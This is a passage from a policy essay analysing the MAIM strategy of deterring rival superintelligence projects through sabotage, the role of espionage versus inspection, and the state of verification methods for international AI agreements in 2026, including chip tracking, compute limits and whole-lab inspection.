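Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Outsiders could monitor these more easily and would have longer to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that earlier lines might be necessary and say that better transparency would help states commit to them. But an earlier line forbids more. A country that complies by giving up large data centers loses many of AI's benefits, so it has less to lose if it makes a bid and rivals stop it.

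### Whether sabotage can stop a determined state

In 2025 Iskander Rehman, Mazarr and another RAND colleague published *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, which questions whether the threat of sabotage would deter. In the passage Hendrycks and Khoja quote, the paper argues that a country that stops its AI development suffers essentially the same loss as one whose program is sabotaged, so it might as well continue. L in the formula would then be zero, and rivals would need a 100% chance of stopping the bid to deter it.

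That is correct if holding back means giving up AI. But MAIM asks a country to give up only its most dangerous projects, and an attack on its data centers might also destroy profitable services. L is then well above zero. The strategy therefore depends on telling the two kinds of project apart when deciding which projects are off limits and when choosing targets.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAIM could be useful even against a state that insisted on racing. The threat might steer it toward less dangerous methods. It would have to divert money from research to protecting its data centers. If it refused all talks and inspections and kept building, other countries would know that it was intent on racing. These benefits are real, but they amount to slowing a race and learning about it, which is less than the stalemate that the name MAIM implies.

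It is uncertain how much a project could be slowed by sabotage. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet affected only about 11% of the centrifuges within its reach, according to an estimate in MIRI's essay. Abecassis has taken part in exercises in which players act out an AI race between the United States and China. The players often sabotaged each other, but in the exercises Abecassis had seen, this only slowed AI development and never halted it.

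Mazarr writes that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Delaney is less pessimistic, because computing power is currently concentrated in places that are fairly easy to attack. They may have different tasks in mind. Destroying a country's whole AI industry would take hundreds of strikes, but delaying its most advanced project by six months might take only a few. Delaney also mentions sabotage that nobody discovers until later, or that China merely claims to have carried out. Either might make American commanders afraid to trust their own AI.

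Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program by force. But according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), American and Israeli attempts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and to pressure it into negotiating its program away have not so far succeeded. Iran is much weaker than the countries attacking it, and China would be a far harder target. Supporters of MAIM can say that they want only a few years' delay, until countries can agree on something more stable. A campaign that falls short of its main aim may still cause that delay.

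### Escalation

The RAND commentary's gravest warning, quoted by Mazarr, is that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each government would watch the other's laboratories with near paranoia, without knowing when the critical moment had come. Waiting would be risky, because a rival that reached superintelligence might then be able to block any attack. A government in a nuclear crisis can wait if its submarines are safe, but under MAIM it may fear that it is about to lose its only chance to act.

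Hendrycks and Khoja object that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. Governments, they argue, would spy on each other, misread what they found and consider attacking even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They say MAIM adds precautions: an agreed ladder of responses, regular talks, inspections, and data centers built far from cities. They also reject the RAND authors' description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive". In their view, a state that sabotages the project of a rival seeking total dominance is defending itself against an aggressor.

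The reply is a good answer to anyone who assumes that a race without MAIM would be peaceful. It is less convincing on whether announcing a policy of sabotage would make things worse. Such a policy would give each country a reason to hide and fortify its projects, and its rivals would see those precautions as preparation for a bid for AI dominance. MAIM's proponents want an agreement against fortification for this reason, but that agreement would also need to be verified.

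Disguised sabotage also fails as a warning. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, compares MAIM with nuclear deterrence and raises worries about retaliation and about identifying the attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM requires neither retaliation nor identification, because the expectation of sabotage can deter a project even if nobody learns who was responsible. That is true of deterrence in general, but they also want early acts of sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line, and a rival that thinks it has a run of faulty chips won't get that warning.

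Hidden attacks could also make war more likely. Rendall and colleagues describe how a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. It would overestimate its strength, while its rival, knowing about the breach, would expect to win, so neither would back down.

Some RAND researchers would rather prepare for advanced AI than try to stop it by force. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to focus on avoiding strategic disaster however AI develops, without trying to win the race or slow it. Mazarr recommends nearly the reverse of MAIM. The United States would harden and disperse its AI systems, and Washington and Beijing would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in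 many small steps, which would leave no single moment when a country had to strike or submit. The promise would be hard to verify, though, because a government can prepare a cyberattack without building anything visible to satellites.

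## Whether espionage can replace inspection

MAIM relies on spies to tell a government when a rival's AI project has become dangerous enough to sabotage. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed it, call a treaty toothless without verification mechanisms. These positions are hard to reconcile, because spies who know enough to justify an attack should also know enough to catch a country breaking an agreement. If they would miss a violation, a government that attacks on their word risks acting on bad information.

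### The equivalence argument

Suppose an agreement forbids exactly what MAIM is meant to deter, such as handing all AI research over to a large fleet of AI systems. The argument then runs:

1. To deter a forbidden project by threatening sabotage, a state must be able to detect it while there is still time to stop it.
2. To police an agreement against the same project, a state needs no better detection than that.
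3. Espionage can detect the project in time.
4. Therefore, espionage can police the agreement.

Conversely, someone who accepts the first two premises but thinks spies couldn't police the agreement must also think spies couldn't detect the project in time to sabotage it. In that case, MAIM could not begin with espionage alone, though its proponents say it can.

A bluff can deter even without detection, because a laboratory may hold back merely for fear that spies are reading its messages. The same fear would discourage a country from cheating on an agreement, so bluffing helps agreements as well as deterrence.

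The premise that an agreement needs no better detection than MAIM's threat is true only if the two cover the same thing. A pacing agreement might limit how fast models improve, which spies would find harder to measure than whether a project exists. Other agreements would be easier to police than MAIM. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that may be building nuclear weapons and a rival that imperfectly observes its efforts and progress. Without an agreement, the rival waits to attack until the weapons seem imminent, so it has to judge how far the program has got. If an agreement bans the program altogether, the rival only has to discover that it exists. For AI, a ban on large unregistered clusters of chips would have the same advantage.

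A state that detects a violation must also respond to it. Under MAIM, the response is sabotage, but a government could use the same threat to enforce an agreement. MIRI notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligence, proposed this in 2023, when he called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike.

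Research on nuclear weapons suggests that force and agreement often go together. In a separate paper, Bas and Coe find that a nonproliferation deal is possible only if the two sides would otherwise end up in a costly conflict. Sanctions can enforce a deal made early in a weapons program, and the threat of immediate conflict can enforce one made when the program is close to success. They report that the historical record supports these predictions. If AI is similar, a credible threat of sabotage makes an agreement more feasible.

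That leaves the premise that espionage can detect a forbidden project in time.

### What outsiders can see

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, disputes this premise in the AI Frontiers essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. He thinks MAIM depends too much on three visible signs of progress: chips, computing power and data centers. New algorithms, new model architectures and ways of learning more from the same data could be just as important, and they are mostly hidden.

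Arnold's main example is R1, the model DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with much less infrastructure than its American competitors and partly credited better algorithms. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions the common assumption that great powers will recognize the critical threshold before a rival reaches it.

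R1 is good evidence that intelligence agencies can miss a breakthrough. But it only nearly caught up with American models, and DeepSeek published it, so the United States lost little by noticing late. A secret breakthrough would have to be much bigger to give its owner a decisive advantage, and the owner would probably still need a lot of chips to exploit it.

Arnold describes two mistakes that poor observation could cause. In one, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is racing ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States sabotages the project, and China retaliates. In the other, American spies miss a powerful new architecture, and China reaches superintelligence before anyone responds.

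A government that suspects its rival of a breakthrough can wait for better evidence or attack at once. Waiting risks permanent defeat if the suspicion is right. The rival knows this, so it has a reason to strike first if it believes it is under suspicion.

The speed of AI development makes the choice harder, since a laboratory might make and use a breakthrough before foreign agencies understood what had happened. *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe 2012), which contains an early version of Bas and Coe's model, assumes that American intelligence would get definitive information about the stage of a nuclear program once every two to ten years. That interval is only an assumption, but an AI laboratory can go through several generations of models in two years.

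The United States may also have the harder job. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, and says that weak security leaves even the biggest of them exposed to Chinese spies. Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate, because they have close ties to a government that can watch its own citizens with few restrictions. (Outsiders can at least examine the models that Chinese companies release openly.)

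Spying can itself cause a crisis. A spy who can tell whether a laboratory is close to superintelligence can probably also steal its methods, and the laboratory's government cannot know which the spy intended. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller suggests that China might prefer to let the Americans lead and obtain their results through espionage. A state with that plan would want many spies but have little reason to sabotage the project it was copying. States may also spread false information to make their programs look less advanced than they are.

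Arnold would improve MAIM by tracking more signs of progress, including talent, energy and algorithms, and by setting clear thresholds for action. But a government can't track another country's algorithms from outside. It would need deeper access to the laboratories, through more spying or through inspection.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer, as they do to other critics, that these dangers come from the race and not from MAIM. They are also more confident in espionage than Arnold is. They argue that security at most laboratories is too lax to keep a capable state from getting their information, and they expect automated AI research to leave time to act.

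These are reasonable answers to Arnold, but they also help the case for an agreement. If laboratories are easy to spy on, spies could catch violations of an agreement too. And if MAIM shares the problem of poor visibility with other strategies, that problem is no special reason to reject agreements. Hendrycks and Khoja write that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt without a robust way to "detect and deny" violations, but by their own account espionage can detect a dangerous project and sabotage can deny it.

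Proponents of MAIM could reply that, unlike an agreement, it can begin without China's consent. That is a real advantage, but getting China to agree is a separate problem from verifying that it complies.

### What an alarm is worth

The quality of espionage matters because dangerous projects are probably much rarer than ordinary ones. Suppose that 5% of the foreign AI projects an intelligence agency watches are forbidden. The agency raises the alarm over 80% of the forbidden projects and, by mistake, over 10% of the permitted ones. The numbers are invented, but they describe a fairly good agency. The chance that an alarm is correct is

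(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.04 / 0.135 ≈ 30%

So about seven alarms in ten are false, simply because there are so many permitted projects to make mistakes about.

Now suppose that inspectors visit the suspicious site. They recognize 90% of forbidden projects and wrongly condemn 5% of permitted ones, and whatever misled the spies doesn't also mislead them. If they confirm the alarm, the chance that it is correct rises to

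(0.04 × 0.90) / (0.04 × 0.90 + 0.095 × 0.05) = 0.036 / 0.04075 ≈ 88%

The table gives the results for 1,000 projects.

| Evidence | Forbidden projects | Permitted projects | Chance that a project is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Spies raise the alarm | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Alarm, and inspectors confirm it | 36 | 5 | 88% |
| Alarm, but inspectors find nothing | 4 | 90 | 4% |
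| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
| No alarm, and inspectors find nothing | 1 | 812 | 0.1% |

A government without inspectors has to act on the 30% or wait. If it acts, it will usually hit a permitted project. If it waits, its spies may learn more, but a forbidden project may also succeed in the meantime. A second report from the spies may add very little, because if they mistook a stockpile of chips for a secret training program the first time, they will probably do so again. An inspection is useful partly because it can go wrong in different ways than spying does.

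Whether a 30% chance is enough to justify an attack depends on the kind of attack. In the earlier example of a rival deciding whether to sabotage a project, a quiet cyberattack was worthwhile if the chance of a real bid for superintelligence exceeded 1%, and a missile strike if it exceeded 50%. An alarm would justify the cyberattack but not the missiles. The cyberattack would be worthwhile even without an alarm, because the spies could have missed a forbidden project. The chance falls below 1% only if inspectors also find nothing.

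Mistaken attacks also weaken deterrence, because they punish countries that hold back. Suppose spies review a rival's program every six months, a forbidden project takes six months, and every alarm leads to a successful attack. A country that starts a forbidden project has an 80% chance of losing it. A country that holds back for five years goes through ten reviews, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm. If the reviews are independent, it has a 65% chance of suffering at least one mistaken attack.

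In the earlier formula for deterrence with mistaken attacks, p ≥ (G + rL) / (G + L), r is now 65%. If G is 9 and L is 6, as before, the threat deters only if p, the chance of stopping a bid, is at least 86%. With spies, p is 80%, so deterrence fails.

If the government attacked only after inspectors had confirmed an alarm, it would stop fewer bids (72%), because the inspectors would wrongly clear some forbidden projects. But the chance of attacking a country that held back for five years would drop to about 5%, and the p needed for deterrence to 62%, so the threat would now work.

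Formal models of preventive war reach similar conclusions. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, find that if everyone can see a state decide to arm, the threat of preventive war deters it from arming and keeps the peace. If a state might arm in secret, its rivals may attack without conclusive evidence. In Bas and Coe's model, imperfect observation can lead both to surprise proliferation and to mistaken wars. In Coe's simulations, better intelligence makes mistaken wars less likely, but if intelligence is poor to begin with, a small improvement can make proliferation more likely, because the observing state becomes willing to wait longer before it attacks.

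Inspections help only if governments believe the findings. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and by March 2003 had found no evidence that it had revived its nuclear weapons program. The US government trusted its own intelligence instead and invaded, then found no stockpiles of banned weapons. In the table, an alarm that inspectors don't confirm still leaves a 4% chance of a forbidden project, which a government may consider too high if it is frightened enough.

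### Differences between spying and inspection

The best case against the equivalence argument is that spies and inspectors learn different things and that governments use what they learn differently.

Spies may discover things that inspectors can't. Inspectors go only where an agreement lets them, and their hosts can prepare for the visit. A spy who reads officials' messages might learn about an undeclared site, or about a plan to cheat before anyone carries it out. So espionage might be enough to deter violations even where inspection would miss them.

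A government that signs an agreement can still use spies to decide which sites to inspect, and it can act on what they find elsewhere, as the United States did when it accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty. An agreement can also make spying easier. It could forbid countries to hide large clusters of chips, much like the 1972 promise not to interfere with satellites. Under MAIM, a country that hides its chips breaks no promise and may just be protecting them from sabotage. If a requirement to register large clusters removed most of the innocent explanations and cut the false alarm rate from 10% to 1%, about 81% of the same spies' alarms would be correct, even without inspectors.

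A more important difference is that a government can use secret evidence to choose a target for sabotage without explaining itself to anyone. To enforce an agreement, it may have to persuade allies to join in sanctions, and they will want to see the evidence. Publishing an intercepted message would show the rival how the government got it, but the rival could deny everything if the message stayed secret. Coe's model of nonproliferation deals assumes that evidence of cheating is public and credible, which a spy's report usually isn't.

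Secret evidence is also unfair to innocent countries. A country can't rebut an accusation if it doesn't know what the accusation is based on, or even that anyone has made it. With inspections, it can show inspectors that the accusation is false.

How much this matters depends on the penalty for breaking an agreement. Sanctions by many countries need evidence that those countries can examine. But if the penalty is that the United States goes back to racing, the president has to convince only a few people in Washington, who can all read the secret reports. MAIM has the same difficulty if sabotage stops being secret, because a government that bombed a data center would have to justify it to its allies and public, and decide whether to expose its sources.

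A deterrer can also tolerate more false alarms, at least if its attacks are mild. Corrupting a training run because of a false alarm might set a foreign company back a few weeks, and the company might never find out why. Wrongly accusing China of cheating could destroy a working agreement. A 30% chance of being right might therefore be enough to justify mild sabotage but not withdrawal from a treaty.

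However, a government that is party to an agreement can respond to a first alarm by asking for an explanation or requesting a visit instead of withdrawing. Either step is less drastic than even mild sabotage. The nuclear agreements of 1972 provided for a commission where the superpowers could raise such questions in private. An agreement with a similar procedure could tolerate more false alarms than MAIM, because most of them would lead only to discussion.

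The equivalence argument therefore fails for cheap, secret sabotage that does little harm when it hits the wrong project. Intelligence could be good enough to guide such sabotage but too poor to sustain an agreement. But this kind of sabotage is the least likely to stop a determined country. Before launching missile strikes, or any campaign severe enough to end a major project, a government would need evidence at least as good as it would need to accuse a treaty partner of cheating.

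### How AI could change espionage

AI may soon let spies see much more than they do now. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in every completed run, the two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network that had no active defenders. A state with AI systems like these might break into the networks of many more laboratories than its human hackers could, and read the training records an inspector would ask to see.

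AI can also help find physical objects. *AI and ISR*, an essay on intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, points out that machine learning is unusually good at picking a faint signal out of noise, and so could expose mobile missile launchers that depend on concealment. The same methods could help find hidden data centers, but they could not show what the chips inside are computing.

Defenders will have AI too. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects that a leap in the ability to attack computer systems would bring a leap in the ability to find and fix their weaknesses, so the net effect is unclear if both sides have the technology. A country that expected hackers could also keep its most sensitive work off any outside network, or plant false records for them to steal. Arnold expects AI to make such disinformation more convincing.

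Hackers also lose their access once the laboratory fixes the flaw that let them in, and they may not notice if the laboratory leaves them connected to a decoy. Inspectors can be fooled too, but they know when their hosts have refused to let them into a building. If an agreement guarantees access, other governments can treat that refusal as a breach without revealing any intelligence sources.

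## How far AI agreements can be verified in 2026

Guaranteed access is useful only if inspectors know which buildings to visit and can tell what the chips inside are doing. In December 2026 the United States and China could check each other's largest data centers fairly well if they let inspectors see almost everything, but they couldn't yet do so without revealing secrets. Nobody had a dependable way to find a small hidden cluster of chips.

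### Finding data centers and chips

An agreement would probably start with each country declaring its large data centers and its stock of AI chips. The other country would then have to check that the list was complete.

New chips are the easiest part to verify because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data center. Any factory they couldn't track would have to stop production. For now, a plant able to make frontier chips is too big and complex to build covertly.

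No such system exists yet, and millions of chips are already in use. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips it counts to the companies that own them. *How to Catch a GPU* suggests that investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough and very high upper limit on the size of a secret cluster. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch has matched just 15% of the chips to specific buildings, although it looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources.

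Satellites can help find large data centers. Researchers measure the size of computing clusters in H100s, a unit named after an Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about ten megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which are unusual on such a small building. In one test, software that searched satellite images recognized every data center above ten megawatts but missed all the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s has the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit inside a 12-meter container.

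These results assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. *How to Catch a GPU* warns that a government trying to hide its chips might conceal 10,000 H100s or even 100,000, though the larger number would be difficult. Electricity records are of limited help because cryptocurrency mines and smelters also draw a lot of power around the clock, and a cheating government could falsify its utilities' records. Intelligence agencies may do better than these public methods, particularly at large sites, where more people know what is going on.

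A declaration of chips and sites reveals little about how anyone trains a model. Its main drawback is that rivals could use it as a list of targets for sabotage, so armies and intelligence agencies would be reluctant to include their own clusters. Governments could ask cloud companies to report suspicious customers, as banks must do to help catch money launderers, but this wouldn't fill the gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that an organization with its own chips doesn't need a cloud company.

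If inspectors can track all new chips, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. The hidden stock would then become a steadily smaller share of the world's computing power, but it would still be dangerous if it was large enough to train a forbidden model by itself.

### Limits on the size of training runs

Many proposed agreements would limit how many arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. The strictest detailed proposal, MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. It would also bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored site. Other draft agreements set the ban at 10^25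 or 10^27.

Verification depends heavily on which limit is chosen. The table shows how long a hidden cluster would take to exceed the lowest and highest of these limits, assuming each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of its maximum.

| Hidden H100s | What searchers would have to find | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A container | 10 months | 800 years |
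| 1,000 | A building with ordinary cooling | 1 month | 80 years |
| 10,000 | A building with conspicuous cooling, unless disguised | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | A very large site, difficult to hide | 7 hours | 10 months |

A cheater would need close to 100,000 chips to break the higher limit within a year, but only about 100 to break the lower one, and no satellite could find a cluster that small. So the agreement that restricts AI most is also the hardest to verify. The 16-chip rule would make any larger unregistered cluster a violation in itself, but inspectors would still have to find it.

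However, missing a small violation may not matter much. DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. A country that secretly trained a model with four times the computing allowed by the MIRI limit would only match that. By the standard Paul Nitze applied to hidden Soviet missiles, a verification system that missed such a run might still be effective, because the violation would bring little military advantage.

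That argument gets weaker every year, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^27 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over six years. A single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold. Developers may also learn to spread a training run across many small sites without losing much efficiency, and inspectors would then have to find and watch all of them. Any limit on computing power therefore has to be lowered regularly, and it becomes harder to enforce each time.

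Inside declared data centers, inspectors know where the chips are but have to check that the operator isn't hiding a forbidden run among permitted work. In one method, the operator logs everything the chips do, and inspectors repeat parts of it. Suppose the log has 1,000 segments and the operator has falsified 50. If inspectors rerun 60 random segments, they have about a 96% chance of picking at least one of the false ones. They don't need to repeat the whole run, which might take as much computing as training the model did.

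This catches false entries in the log but not work that the operator left out. To find missing work, inspectors would measure the chips' electricity use, estimate how much computing that represents, and compare the result with the log. Such estimates have a margin of error. A site with 100,000 H100s can perform about 10^26 operations a month, so if the measurements left 5% unexplained, the operator could hide 5 × 10^24 operations every month. That is five times MIRI's limit, but at that rate, reaching 10^27 operations would take more than 16 years.

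Neither method is ready for use against a determined government. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which researchers at RAND and elsewhere published in July 2025, lists several unsolved problems. An operator might write programs that look innocent when inspectors rerun them. Inspectors would also need tamper-proof enclosures for the chips and a computer cluster that both countries trusted to rerun the work.

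### What a cluster is doing

Under some agreements, inspectors would have to find out what kind of work the chips were doing, not just count operations. For example, two countries might agree to stop training new models but keep using existing ones, or to forbid AI systems from conducting AI research without human direction.

Inspectors can already verify AI agreements if companies give them enough access. In their August 2026 article for AI Frontiers, Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja propose "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors could read, but not change, the internal messages, work logs, code and chip-use records of the other country's AI companies. The companies already keep most of these records for their own purposes, and AI could help inspectors search them. Inspectors could start with the jobs that used the most computing power and check whether any were forbidden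 research. The main drawback is that inspectors would learn nearly everything the company knows.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six "layers" of checks on large-scale computing, meaning thousands of chips running for several months. Three rely on people and three on technology.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness and main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a trustworthy record of their own activity | Some exist, but the countries may not trust the manufacturer |
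| Network taps | Devices read the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | Could be added to existing chips, but the analysis is unsolved |
| Sensors | Meters measure power use and other signs of activity | Could be added to existing chips, but operators might fool them |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations in return for protection or money | Nearly ready, but depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
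| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Nearly ready, but people may lie successfully |
| Intelligence | Agencies spy on the other country | In use, but outsiders can't easily check the findings |

With several layers, a cheater who defeats one may still be caught by another. The paper outlines a plausible answer to every technical problem it identifies. But according to the paper, states could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress.

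The technology is attractive because it could protect secrets. As Lawfare explains, one country could run an agreed program on its private data and prove to the other that the result was genuine, without showing the data. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describe how this might work for AI:

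1. As a data center works, its chips or network equipment turn the data and programs into short codes. A code reveals nothing about the data, but it would no longer match if anyone changed the data later.
2. Inspectors from the other country receive the codes.
3. The operator takes the original data to a neutral data center that the two countries have built together and guard together.
4. Computers there confirm that the data matches the codes, then test whether the work followed the rules.
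5. The inspectors learn only whether it did.

Harack and colleagues judge that governments couldn't verify rules on data-center computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They think new equipment outside the chips might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install. New features inside chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and data centers would have to replace the old ones. These forecasts are fairly cautious because they assume that training works well when spread across locations, that algorithms improve quickly and that armies will want to keep some of their AI work secret. Harack and colleagues think states could already verify a promise to pool resources for a shared project, but that detailed rules for AI weapons would remain hard to verify even after five years.

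One obstacle is that nobody can fully examine an advanced chip without destroying it. China might suspect that an American chip contained a secret way to leak data, and the United States might suspect that a Chinese one reported false information. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper from a leading machine learning conference, addresses this problem with a method for recording all traffic between a cluster and the outside world without any processor that both sides have to trust. Somebody still has to check that the recorded traffic matches the declared work and that the work was allowed, and the method can't detect undeclared chips.

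Scientists also can't measure how dangerous a model is the way INF inspectors could measure the neutrons coming from a missile. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, whereas methods for looking inside a neural network don't yet give conclusive results. This is a serious problem for an agreement that forbids dangerous abilities, but less of one for an agreement that limits computing, because instruments can measure electricity and network traffic.

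The crude alternative is to turn the chips off, because it is far easier to confirm that a data center is using no power than to work out what a busy one is doing. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (December 2026), a summary by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean closing data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites. On this view, better tools would let the data centers reopen. Closing them would be very expensive for countries whose businesses, hospitals and governments depend on AI, but an agreement would still be possible without the missing technology.

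Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on these questions together. In November 2026 Shih, Song and colleagues, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, set out three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Judging by these labels, oversight means human inspectors, proof means the short codes, and infrastructure means taps and chip features. Shih and colleagues say the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and work with public authorities and companies. The paper's existence is encouraging, but neither government has committed to its ideas.

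### Whether research has slowed

MIRI's draft agreement would also restrict research, because better algorithms undermine any limit on computing. Research restrictions are the hardest part to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a separate June 2026 paper by Aaron Scher, the draft's lead author, cites a study of the inventions behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those inventions with the computing power of fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

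Some features of AI research make it easier to police. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in big ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. Only a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and inspectors could interview many of them. Making the research illegal would also deter most companies and investors. Scher informally guesses that total research effort would fall to 1% to 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative.

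Scher lists 28 verification measures and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence would be the most effective against secret projects. Governments could introduce both quickly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects for the financial fraud they report, and an AI agreement could offer similar rewards, with asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors could also demand to visit a suspicious site at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members request such inspections, which the inspected country can't refuse, but no member has ever requested one.

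For known laboratories, Scher prefers automated code checks by AI, much as Hendrycks and colleagues suggested using AI inspectors for data centers. Human inspectors would have to be sure that the AI received all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

Another of Scher's ideas resembles Nitze's argument that hidden missiles were of little use without visible tests. A secret group with a few hidden chips might discover a better way to train AI, but it would want a large cluster to take full advantage of the discovery. If inspectors monitor all the large clusters and check the code for new training methods, the group can't use its discovery there without being exposed. This makes the results of secret research less valuable, although it doesn't stop the research itself.

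This works only if the group needs a large cluster. Scher regards secret data centers as the most difficult challenge, especially once AI can do the research. Until then, a secret project needs rare experts as well as chips, and the experts may reveal it, perhaps in exchange for asylum. Afterwards it needs only chips, and running an AI researcher takes far fewer of them than training one. This change is already under way, and an agreement would be easier to verify if it took effect before AI could do most research unaided.

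Monitoring research would also be highly intrusive. Inspectors might read scientists' messages, put monitoring software on their computers and review their papers before publication. Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or suppress harmless research by mistake. He is also unsure how well countries could verify restrictions on research.

### The dispute over readiness

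Choussat and Khoja argue that an international slowdown requires political will but no new technology. Dan Hendrycks suggested whole-lab inspection to them, although in 2025 he had rejected a voluntary moratorium partly because verification mechanisms were missing. Goldstein (2026) is much more pessimistic in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. He finds four obstacles to arms control in Anthropic's June report on recursive self-improvement and adds a fifth.

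Anthropic says that the system for verifying the INF Treaty and others like it took decades to build, and that there won't be that much time for AI. The satellites and habits of negotiation behind the treaty did take decades, but American inspectors entered Soviet missile bases in July 1988, seven months after the signing. Human inspection can start quickly once governments agree to it. Secure chips and network taps can't be put in place quickly, so the objection is stronger against an agreement that depends on them.

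**Concealment.** Anthropic says that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, that their inputs have many uses and that the incentive to cheat is enormous. It is right about small clusters and about what happens inside a known data center that admits no inspectors. But a cluster of 100,000 chips is very hard to hide. Choussat and Khoja believe that the United States and China could confidently count the world's chips by auditing the companies that make them. They are probably right about new chips, but they seem too optimistic about chips already sold, because about a million might remain unaccounted for.

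**Other developers.** An agreement has to stop everyone who could use a pause to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the United States and China paused, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years. A deal between the two governments would therefore be useful at first even if it covered nobody else, and would give them time to bring others in.

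Goldstein argues that a pause could not be enforced without control of the chip supply chain, including physical devices to verify how people use the chips. He is probably right that controlling the supply is necessary, but the supply chain is also where verification has the best prospects, because so few companies are involved. Physical devices would be less urgent if both countries accepted human inspectors or turned the chips off.

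Goldstein thinks China is unlikely to cooperate and has shown interest in safeguards mainly to reduce the American lead. This could prevent an agreement, but whether inspectors could verify one is a separate question. His article also predates the September announcement of an AI dialogue between the two governments. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the governments to use that dialogue to prepare verification measures.

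The two sides disagree about how many hidden chips there could be, and they may also disagree about how well inspectors would perform against a government that was helping a company deceive them. Choussat and Khoja compare evading whole-lab inspection to taking off from a runway without the air traffic controller noticing, but a controller knows where the runways are, while inspectors might not know where all the chips are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls the effectiveness of interviews and whistleblowers unclear, and Harack and colleagues don't think an agreement should depend mainly on people. No one has tested whole-lab inspection between rival powers, so its supporters can't settle the question with evidence.

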